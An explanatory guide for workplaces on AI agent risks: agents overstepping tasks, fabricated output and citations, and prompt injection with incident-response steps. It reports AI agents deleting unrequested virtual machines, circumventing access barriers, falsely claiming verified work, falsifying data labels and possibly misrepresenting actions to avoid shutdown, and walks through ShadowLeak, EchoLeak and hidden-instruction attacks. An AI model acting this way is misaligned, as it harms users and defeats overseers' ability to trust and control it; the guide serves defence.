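In July, Sol scored 0.98 on asking before making payments, but it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the relevant September tests, even with the policy. These results are compatible because the tests differ. A model may ask reliably when a payment is obvious but fail to ask when it wrongly infers the user has already agreed. The policy helped Sol far more than Astra, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks.

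OpenAI designed the September test to provoke failures, so failure rates will be lower in ordinary work. Its newer models may also do better, as the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared after the test, on 17 November. But as long as confirmation requests depend on the model, an employer can't count on one before every payment. A spending limit at the bank would apply even without a request.

### Agents that go further than asked

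Many of these failures involve no attacker. Anthropic describes agents that understand what the user wants but take steps the user wouldn't approve, and agents that misjudge what an action will affect. In one example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing task. The agent picked the task with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

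OpenAI reports a similar case with GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When Sol couldn't find them, it deleted three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than the previous model, although still rarely, and suspects that greater persistence was part of the reason. Persistence makes an agent useful on long tasks, but it can also lead the agent to work around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose.

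OpenAI later tested this by putting agents in office settings where they had just met a barrier, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside safeguards. But newer models don't automatically behave better. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI held back a model in September because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

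An agent can also leak data when it tries to work around an obstacle in a routine job. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode blocked the attempt. An office agent that can't attach a large file might similarly try a public file-sharing service.

Clear instructions leave less room for such guesses. An agent told to "tidy the shared drive" has to decide what is rubbish. A clearer instruction would be "List the files in the 2023 Events folder that nobody has opened for a year, and don't move or delete anything." It also helps to tell the agent to stop and report if it can't find something or lacks access. The agent may not follow these instructions perfectly, so an employee who only wants a list should also give it read-only access.

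### Personal agents connected to work accounts

Some agents now keep working after the user closes the window. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 as "always-on" agents. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring tasks, and can follow up by email, text message or Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee with a personal subscription might connect a work calendar to avoid double bookings, then add the work mailbox so the agent can rearrange meetings.

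The security tests are encouraging. OpenAI ran 100 simulations in which Dots received 500 emails each, including 16,600 attack emails across all simulations, and recorded no successful attacks. With only 100 simulations, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3% of simulations. An automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote the emails, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train the model to resist attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and how it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response and says the remaining known attacks are difficult to carry out.

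A more worrying result for employers comes from a test in which OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks with changing limits, which Dots had to work out from business records and other clues. It overstepped those limits in 8.6% of trials when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these cases was severe, and they included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. An agent that handles both family errands and a company mailbox could, for example, mention a client's merger in a message to a travel agency.

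The employer also has little control over a personal agent. The vendor's terms for personal accounts apply, the company may have no record of what the agent did, and the agent's saved notes may remain after the employee leaves. Staff should not connect a work account to a personal agent unless the employer has approved that particular connection. An employee who has already connected one without approval should remove the agent's permission in the work account's settings, because deleting the agent may not cancel its access.

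## Checking AI output for fabrication

An AI assistant can give a customer the wrong delivery date or cite a study that doesn't exist, even when its access is tightly limited and no attacker has interfered with it. Permissions limit what the assistant can do with a mistake, but people may still believe the mistake. Fabrications are rarely obvious from the wording, so staff have to check the output against something else, such as the source, the accounts or the sent folder.

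### Why models produce false statements

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a model learns to produce text like the writing in an enormous collection of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this stage would lead to false statements even if every document were true. Some facts, such as the spelling of common words, follow patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday appears once in the collection, or never, the model has learned what a birthday looks like but has little basis for choosing the right date, so it produces a likely one.

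The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a downloadable model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in January, June and July, but the author's birthday is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows mathematically that a model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier job of judging whether statements are valid. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will therefore write errors too. The paper also predicts errors on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

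In the second stage, makers refine the model, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests hinder this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. The researchers want the field to change how its main tests are scored, because adding a few tests for fabrication won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

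OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on a set of short factual questions. The earlier model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave.

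Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which adds to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible fabrication can therefore earn a higher rating than an admission of ignorance.

Researchers disagree about whether better training could end fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, as well as evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, if that reply doesn't count as one. So models can probably become much better at declining to answer, but staff shouldn't expect one that answers everything and is always right.

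### What search and cited sources leave unsolved

Many assistants now search the web or company files before they answer. This helps most with rare facts, because the model can copy a date from a page in its context instead of guessing. A citation also gives the reader somewhere to check, but the cited page may not support the sentence beside it.

The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes tests of Perplexity, a search service that puts citations in its answers. The company Haus Research checked 1,826 citations behind factual claims about 210 technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page wouldn't open or contained none of the cited figures, so a reader often couldn't have confirmed the claim from the link. The claim may still be true, however, and a page that blocks an auditor's software may open for a person.

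In the second audit, which looked at the quality of the pages, Trellner Research found three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages aimed at AI search services. The sites had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. An employee who opened one of those pages would have found the recommendation there, exactly as cited. Before buying, the employee also needs to know who wrote the page and why.

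Specialist tools also fabricate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that search a library of documents before answering. Those systems have probably improved since, but they fabricated even with good documents to draw on.

A genuine internal file can be out of date. For example, if an employee asks for the hotel allowance in Paris, the assistant might quote £140 from the 2023 travel policy. The policy does say £140, but the company raised the limit last spring in a file that the search didn't find. Omissions are even harder to notice. If a summary of a lease describes the rent, term and deposit correctly but leaves out the clause that lets the landlord end the lease with three months' notice, checking each sentence of the summary won't reveal the problem.

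Staff may also not know whether the model ran a search. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test in which models had to do tasks that would normally need a search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that the tool was unavailable. If an answer about this week's prices has no links, it may come entirely from what the model learned in training.

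### What current error rates measure

Model makers publish tests of fabrication, but their results don't translate into the share of office summaries that contain an error.

| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chats that users had flagged | Any factual error, in conversations where an older model had made one | Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra substantially fewer than Sol |
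| OpenAI, coding tasks | False reports of finished actions, checks, available tools or continuing work | Sol's rate was four times Astra's |
| Apollo Research, simulated research task | Runs in which the model falsified data labels | Sol 36 of 100, Astra 17 of 10,000 |
| Haus Research, Perplexity | Citations whose page wouldn't open or lacked the cited figures | 34.7% of 1,826 |

OpenAI chose its test conversations and coding tasks because they tend to cause errors, and it says real use should produce far fewer. It also ran the coding test without an instruction that its products include to discourage false reports. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days with Astra and found that the model often recognised it was being tested. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

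The trend is still encouraging. When OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 had. Astra then improved on Sol in every OpenAI test in the table.

Employers can get a more useful estimate of the error rate from their own work, because it reflects their own tasks, files and AI product. A team could take 100 factual claims from last month's AI-assisted documents and compare each with its source. If all 100 are correct, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

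### Invented sources

Fabricated references have appeared in expensive consulting reports. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, after a reader found references to work that didn't exist. The following month, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. Real names make a quick check misleading because a search for the author finds someone who does work on the subject.

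More cases followed in 2026. PwC's Middle East business published reports with fake footnotes, including a web address that ended in "chatgpt.com", according to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). All of the Big Four accounting firms have now had such a case. In November, critics accused Accenture of publishing research with up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026).

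Invented citations also appear in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Even when a published paper cites a work, employees therefore can't assume that the work exists.

The best public record of fabrication comes from court cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, maintains a database of decisions about filings that contain fabricated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases in late November. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline,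 and doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

The decline is probably real, though the last figure covers less than eight weeks and courts may take months to rule on a filing. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, plus a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. It leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed. If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the count would fall faster than the number of errors.

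Most of the people in the database were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a US judge who removed a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In England, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies based an argument on an invented ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

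Fabrications can also come from the AI answers shown in search results. A senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes The Guardian as understanding that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. Staff whose employer has banned chatbots can make the same mistake by copying the AI answer at the top of a results page.

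### False claims about real documents and events

A fabrication about a real document or company is harder to catch, because a search will show that the document or company exists. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations disputed its claims about their use of AI. They included the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The report had been public since October 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, attributed the errors to AI. Emailing each organisation before publication would probably have exposed the errors, whatever their cause.

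Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a court filing didn't exist. The cases were all real, but the filing gave a false account of them. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks and kept the false account, and the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but nobody had compared the argument with the decisions.

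Wrong figures can enter a document in the same way. A model may copy a number from the wrong row, mix up thousands and millions, or calculate a percentage from the wrong starting year. These errors rarely become public, perhaps because companies correct them quietly.

A company can also be made to honour what its chatbot tells a customer. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including fees and interest. Given the date, the chatbot probably wasn't a modern language model, but the same reasoning could apply to one. The sum was small because only one person had complained, and an assistant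 that makes the same false promise to 2,000 customers could cost a company far more.

A model may recommend that a programmer install a software package, a ready-made piece of code, that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish a harmful package under one of them, and then the installation succeeds. A listing in a public catalogue doesn't show that a package is safe, so programmers should also check who published it, when, and whether the project it supposedly belongs to links to it.

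### Agents that report work they haven't done

An agent can also fabricate an account of its own work. OpenAI reports that when its staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent updated a research draft to state falsely that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged the claim, the agent found that its program had been given the expected answer and had never calculated it.

In an office, the equivalent might be an agent that reports reconciling 400 invoices after opening only 60, or one that reports sending an email that is still in the drafts folder. An assistant may also say it will keep watching a price or deliver a report tomorrow when the product can't do any work after the conversation ends. The employee can check the product's settings for a scheduled task, and if there isn't one, the assistant won't do the work.

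If an AI agent reports that "all 400 invoices match", the employee reading it will probably close the task. It helps to ask for something easy to inspect, such as a list of all 400 invoice numbers with the matching payment beside each. The agent could invent entries too, but the employee can count the rows and open ten of the payments in the accounting system.

### Matching the check to the stakes

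Checking everything would use up most of the time that AI saves. How much to check depends on who will rely on the output and how hard a mistake would be to undo.

| Use of the output | What to check |
|---|---|
| Ideas or notes for the author alone | Nothing, until some of it goes into other work |
| An internal summary that colleagues will act on | The figures, names and dates that affect the decision |
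| Anything for customers, regulators or the public | Every factual claim, quotation, citation and promise |
| A payment, a contract or a decision about someone's job or health | All of the above, by a second person working from the original records |

The check itself has four steps:

1. Open the source. A plausible title or a working link doesn't show what the source contains.
2. Find the passage. Search for the quoted words or the figure, then read the text around it.
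3. Recompute the figure. Do the sum again from the numbers in the source.
4. Inspect the actual record or file. Look at the current contract, the account balance or the sent message.

Suppose a draft for the board states that northern sales rose 12%, from £4.2 million to £4.6 million, and cites the September sales report. The first step finds no problem because the report exists. The second step shows that the report gives £4.6 million for this year but £4.1 million for last year. Recalculating gives a 12% rise from £4.1 million, compared with 9.5% from £4.2 million, so the draft's percentage matches the report but its starting figure is wrong. Only the last step, checking the accounting system, reveals that finance has since corrected this year's sales to £4.4 million, which makes the real increase about 7%.

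To find omissions, the employee has to work from the source to the summary. For the lease, that means going through its headings and checking whether the summary includes each important clause. Reading the summary first makes this harder because it influences which parts the employee thinks matter.

Documents with many citations need careful checking even when the error rate is low. Suppose a document has 30 citations, and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%, so the document has about a 45% chance of containing at least one false citation.

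False citations, like successful attacks, probably come in clusters, for instance in hurried documents or those on obscure subjects. Accenture's 15 alleged fabrications were all in one paper. The true chance may therefore be below 45%. The 2% is also only an assumption, and a team should use its own figure if it has one.

A spot check works better when false citations are clustered in the same document. If one of a document's 30 citations is false, checking five at random has a 17% chance of finding it. If three are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 43%. A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to identify careless work but a poor way to clear a document for publication. Checking all 30 at three minutes each takes an hour and a half, which is worth spending to avoid a refund on a consulting contract. An employee without that much time can cut citations the argument doesn't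 need.

Staff can check legal citations faster with a free service from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, which looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists. Hicks notes that the service doesn't show whether the case supports the argument, which takes a careful read, or whether a later court has overturned it, which takes a different database. Even the strongest models sometimes include concessions that the client didn't need to make, so someone who knows the client also has to look for those.

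### Why people check too little

An AI model writes equally smoothly whether or not the study it describes exists, so fluent writing is no longer much evidence that the author took care. It used to be a fair sign, because a person who invented a study would usually struggle to describe its methods convincingly.

Skilled people can accept a wrong AI answer even when they have the evidence to correct it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff that included a business problem for which GPT-4 tended to give a convincing wrong answer. The consultants could find the right answer by comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used it. A current model might well solve this problem, but people's readiness to accept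 a convincing answer may not have changed much.

Rare errors also discourage checking. At an error rate of 2%, someone who carefully checks 50 independent citations has about a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong, and could reasonably start to feel the work is pointless. As models improve, more people will have that experience. Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands as a session went on, and repetition may have a similar effect on people who check citations.

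Telling staff to be careful is unlikely to be enough, as the case of the lawyer who chaired an AI subcommittee shows. Making checks quicker may help more. An employee can ask the assistant to put the page number and exact quotation beside each claim, then search the source for the quotation. Each search takes a few seconds, and an invented quotation produces no result. Naming one person as the checker also helps, because when several colleagues handle a document, each may assume that another has opened the sources, and it can easily reach the client unchecked.

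### Asking a second model to check

A second model can help if it receives the source document and a single claim, because it can look for the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. This is a narrower task than judging the whole text, and an employee can confirm the result by reading the passage. A model that receives only the finished text and the question "Is this accurate?" has to rely on its own training, so it may have the same gaps and the same tendency to guess as the first model.

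Asking the same question several times can also reveal a guess. The three different birthdays were a clear sign that the model was guessing. Matching answers are less informative, because they can all be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but it always answered two or three. Two other companies' models did no better, with answers as high as seven.

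Suppose an automatic checker catches 80% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. By a rough calculation, in documents with 30 citations and a 2% error rate, it would flag about two citations per document, and about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. If its misses are independent, the chance that a document still contains a false citation falls from 45% to about 11%. That is a large gain for little effort, provided somebody opens the flagged sources and doesn't simply delete the citations. An 11% risk may be acceptable for an internal memo, but for a court filing or a published report, a person still has to read the 28 or so sources that weren't flagged.

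Asking an agent whether its own report is true is less reliable than checking directly, for example by looking in the sent folder to see whether it sent an email. Sol found its error when someone challenged the equation. But in Apollo's test, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs, and it sometimes repeated its false claims to a person who asked follow-up questions, or withheld a correction.

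## Recognising manipulation and reporting a problem

An employee who doubts a citation can open the source. Manipulation is harder to check, because an attacker can hide planted text from people and may steal data without changing anything on the employee's screen. The company therefore has to rely mostly on limiting what an assistant can access and do, rather than on staff spotting injections. Staff can still catch some attacks, and an employee's report may be the company's first warning.

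### An attack that left nothing to see

In *ShadowLeak* (2025), the security company Radware describes a way it found to steal email through ChatGPT without leaving any trace at the victim's company. The attack targets an employee who has connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for ChatGPT in tiny or white-on-white text. These take effect only when the employee asks for a summary of the day's emails. ChatGPT then reads them, collects names, addresses and other details from recent messages, adds these details to a web address the attacker controls, and opens that address.

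In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the chat window on the employee's computer sent the stolen data out, so the company's network logs might have recorded the request. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, so the data left without passing through the employee's computer or the company's network, and the company had no traffic to block or examine afterwards.

The simplest version of the attack worked about half the time. The success rate rose considerably when the researchers made the request sound urgent and the web address look like part of an HR compliance check. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI learned of the flaw on 18 June 2025 and fixed it in early August. Radware describes its own tests and reports no theft from a real company.

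Radware points out that awareness training assumes a person can pause, inspect something and refuse. ShadowLeak gave the employee no chance to do this, so being more alert wouldn't have stopped it. An administrator could have stopped it by not allowing the assistant web browsing and mailbox access together. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, goes too far in calling this kind of attack impossible to prevent. Its own advice includes removing hidden text before an assistant reads an email, and giving an assistant separate permissions for reading and acting.

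Planted text can also distort an answer without exposing any data. In a scenario from Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026), a finance analyst receives a link to a real article on a trusted news site. The attacker has added an instruction after the # sign in the web address. Browsers don't send that part to the website, so the page loads normally. The analyst's summarising tool, which the company hasn't approved, passes the whole address to the model, and the model writes a summary that is much more negative than the article. Microsoft notes that the analyst has done nothing unsafe. The analyst could discover the problem only by reading the article.

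Some attacks need a person to finish them, so they have to show the employee something. The false identity check in Bunq's banking app and the false payment task in Barracuda's example both depended on someone believing a message. Staff have the best chance of stopping these attacks.

### Signs that do show

Each of the signs below has a common innocent explanation, so none of them proves an attack on the assistant. Most of the tests take a minute or two.

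| Sign | Innocent explanation | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| The answer raises a task nobody asked about | The product suggests next steps, or the email really does ask for something | Open the original message and look for the task |
| New payment details | The supplier has changed banks | Call the supplier on a number from existing records |
| A link or login request inside a summary | The original contained the link, or a connector needs a new sign-in | Open the service from a bookmark and see whether it asks for a login there |
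| Urgency that seems out of place | The model exaggerated a real deadline | Compare the wording and date with the original |
| An action nobody asked for | The agent misunderstood, or a colleague scheduled the task | Stop the agent, then check the sent folder or the file's history |
| An oddly one-sided summary | The article is one-sided | Read the article |

If the task isn't in the original message, the assistant has either made it up or read text that the employee can't see. The employee can't tell which, and should report it without trying to find out. If the task is visible in the message, the summary was accurate, but the email may still be a fraud.

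A change of bank details therefore needs to be checked through a channel that the sender of the message doesn't control. Replying to the email or calling a number in it isn't enough, because a criminal may have taken over the supplier's mailbox. The employee also shouldn't ask the assistant for the supplier's number, since it may find the one in the criminal's email. A number from the signed contract, or from a supplier record older than the request, is much safer.

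Most apparent signs of manipulation will be harmless. Suppose an assistant adds a stray task by mistake to one summary in 100, and an attacker causes a stray task in one summary in 10,000. About 99% of stray tasks would then be harmless, and an employee who investigated several might reasonably stop checking. This is a good reason to keep the test short and to require it only where a mistake would be expensive, such as a payment.

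Agents can also take strange actions with no attacker involved. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, commented on a news report about an assistant told to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal. An employee who saw an agent do something similar at work wouldn't know whether planted text or poor judgement had caused it, but the first steps in responding are the same.

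### The first hour after a suspected injection

1. Stop the agent and write down the time.
2. Disconnect it from the mailbox, files and other systems, using those systems' own settings.
3. Phone the security team, or the IT help desk if the company has no security team.
4. Keep the conversation and the item that seems to have triggered the problem, such as an email, file or web address.
5. Change any passwords the assistant could have read, starting with those in the conversation.

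An unofficial checklist by AI Investigations (2026) recommends disconnecting the agent first, and suspending its program instead of closing it so that investigators can still examine its memory. Technical staff can follow that order. For everyone else, pressing the stop button is usually quicker, but they still need to disconnect the agent, because one that runs on a vendor's servers may start again at its next scheduled task. An employee who can't find the connector settings within a couple of minutes should call the help desk and ask them to disconnect the agent.

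Phoning is better than emailing because the agent may still be able to read the mailbox. The employee also shouldn't paste the suspicious email into another AI tool for an opinion or forward it to colleagues, whose own assistants may then read the planted text. The email can stay where it is until the security team collects it.

Changing a password may not end a connector's access, because many connectors use a separate digital key, called a token, that keeps working. So steps 2 and 5 are both necessary.

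The security team can then protect everyone else. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises organisations to block the suspicious item so the system can't retrieve it again, and to temporarily require human approval. If an agent has misused its tools, the centre recommends switching it to read-only tools or disabling them. The same email may be in hundreds of inboxes, so one early report can stop it from reaching other people's assistants.

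The assistant may be unavailable for some time. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from a US non-profit that invests in security technology, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends deciding before any system is launched what to do with it while the cause is being investigated. A purchasing team, for example, might go back to sorting supplier emails by hand.

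### The first hour after a confidential file goes to the wrong tool

Suppose an employee uploads a customer list to a personal chatbot account instead of the company one.

1. Stop using the conversation, and don't rate the answer, because some vendors keep rated chats for years.
2. Save a copy of the conversation on a company system, with the name of the account, the name of the file and the time.
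3. Switch off any shared link to the conversation.
4. Phone the security or privacy team.
5. Change any passwords that were in the file.
6. Delete the conversation and the uploaded file when the team agrees.

Many people would delete the chat first, but the vendor may still hold a copy of the chat and the file. Deleting the chat may also remove the only convenient record of what the employee sent. If the list had two versions, one with 40 customers and one with 4,000, the company may have to assume the employee uploaded the larger one.

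Trust Atlas' *AI Incident Response Runbook*, an unofficial template, tells companies not to delete possible evidence and to save any vendor logs before they expire. It also suggests asking the vendor what it received and whether it kept or used the data. The vendor may answer more readily if the company provides the account name and the exact time.

The security team should decide the same day whether to delete the chat, because the vendor may use it for training or show it to a reviewer in the meantime. Asking the chatbot to forget the file does not delete it, and a reply such as "I've deleted it" may be a fabrication.

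### The first hour after a false claim reaches a customer

Suppose an assistant drafts a reply saying a heater is safe to use in a bathroom, although the manual forbids it, and an employee sends the reply.

1. Phone the customer immediately if someone could get hurt or lose money that day.
2. Stop any scheduled or automatic messages that repeat the claim.
3. Keep the assistant's exact output and the message that went out.
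4. Find the correct information in the original record, in this case the manual.
5. Tell a manager, and the legal team if the claim concerns safety, a price or a promise.
6. Send a written correction, then search for other customers who received the same claim.

The safety warning comes first because it can't wait for a full investigation. The employee only needs to tell the customer to stop using the heater in the bathroom and promise to follow up in writing. If the false claim was about a discount, the employee should speak to the legal team before withdrawing the discount, since the company may have to honour it, as Air Canada did with its chatbot's promise.

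The written correction should identify the false statement, give the correct one and explain what the customer should do. An email titled "updated product information" could easily leave the customer relying on the first message. The employee can use an assistant to draft the correction but has to check it against the manual, or the company may send a second false claim.

State of AI's *The AI Incident Response Playbook*, another unofficial guide, also recommends keeping the output word for word. A tidied version could hide whether the mistake came from the model, an old manual or an employee's edit.

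### Why the assistant's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the assistant what happened is quick, but its answer may be another fabrication, particularly if the model has no record of some steps. Planted text still in the context can also shape the reply. In EchoLeak, it did so by telling the assistant not to mention the attacker's email.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or restricted. This is probably rarer at work than ordinary fabrication, but an employee can't tell the two apart from the agent's wording. AI Investigations adds that the agent's answer can contaminate the record and a person's memory of events. If the agent still has access to other systems, a new message could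 also trigger another action.

The sent folder, a file's version history and the product's activity log are better places to look, but even those records can be misleading. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

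Employees can supply information missing from a log of an AI agent's actions. For example, the log may show that the agent changed a supplier's contract at 10:42 on the purchasing clerk's behalf, but only the clerk knows that nobody asked for the change.

Investigators also need records that staff can't create afterwards. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* lists records of who used the tool, what they asked, which documents it opened, what actions it took and which settings administrators changed. In slides for a US government event, Amazon Web Services (2026) warned that customers often lack this evidence, and that it won't exist unless someone collected it before the incident. Full logs are also a risk because they can contain the same secrets as the chats, so the Centre suggests storing redacted versions where the full text is too sensitive.

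Many companies are still working out how to handle such incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thinks very few have a written plan for what to do if they discover that someone has been manipulating their AI assistant for three weeks. Official guidance is also developing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its general advice on security incidents in 2025, and Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, discussed what additions the advice might need for AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from the same day in May, described their work as "sketching the problem space".

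### What to put in a report

A useful report separates what the employee saw from what the employee suspects. It should cover:

- when the problem happened and when the employee noticed it
- which product and account the employee was using
- what the employee asked for, and what the assistant produced or did
- which email, file or page the assistant was reading
- what else it could reach
- what the employee has done since, including anything deleted

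For example, a purchasing clerk could report: "At 10:40 I asked the assistant to summarise this morning's supplier emails. The summary included an instruction to update a supplier's bank details, but I can't find that instruction in any of the emails. I haven't paid anything. The assistant can read my mailbox and the purchasing folder. I stopped it at 10:45 and disconnected it from both. I have kept the chat and deleted nothing."

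The clerk doesn't need to mention prompt injection, because the security team can decide whether the cause was an attack, a fabrication or a fault in the product. An employee who has already deleted the chat should say so, so that the team can ask the vendor for a copy before that is deleted too.

### Why an early report matters

If personal data has leaked, the company may have a legal deadline for reporting it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation responsible for the data must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. That period starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The organisation doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk,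 according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus package*.

This duty belongs to the organisation. An employee who uploads the wrong file has to tell the company promptly so that someone else can decide whether the breach is serious enough to report. The employee doesn't have to contact the regulator.

Suppose the employee uploads the customer list at 4 p.m. on Friday, notices straight away and reports it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours later. If a regulator decided that the company became aware when the employee did, the company would have only seven of its 72 hours left. If the regulator counted from Monday, the company would have the full 72 hours, but it would still have lost a weekend in which it could have closed a shared link or warned customers.

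An employee's first report of a problem can be incomplete, just as a company's first notice to a regulator can be. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects these first notices to remain "very high-level of necessity", with details to follow once the company has investigated.

The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to create a high risk. The change isn't law yet. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed their position, but negotiations couldn't begin until the European Parliament agreed its own. Hickman thinks the extra day will make very little difference to most companies.

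### Whether blame suppresses reporting

Fear of punishment is common. ITPro's *The worst thing an employee could do* cites a 2024 report by the security company Arctic Wolf in which a quarter of workers were too scared to report security problems. Another security company, Egress, found that just over half of employees who fell for phishing faced discipline. TechRadar's *40% of IT leaders scared to admit mistakes due to workplace culture* describes a survey by the software company Adaptavist in which 42% of IT leaders recognised that such fear weakens their company's security.

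These surveys show how people feel, but they can't show how many incidents went unreported as a result. Staff who say they are scared or confident may act differently when they have a serious leak to report. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a research review, warns that reprimanding staff who click on simulated phishing emails may leave them afraid to report real ones.

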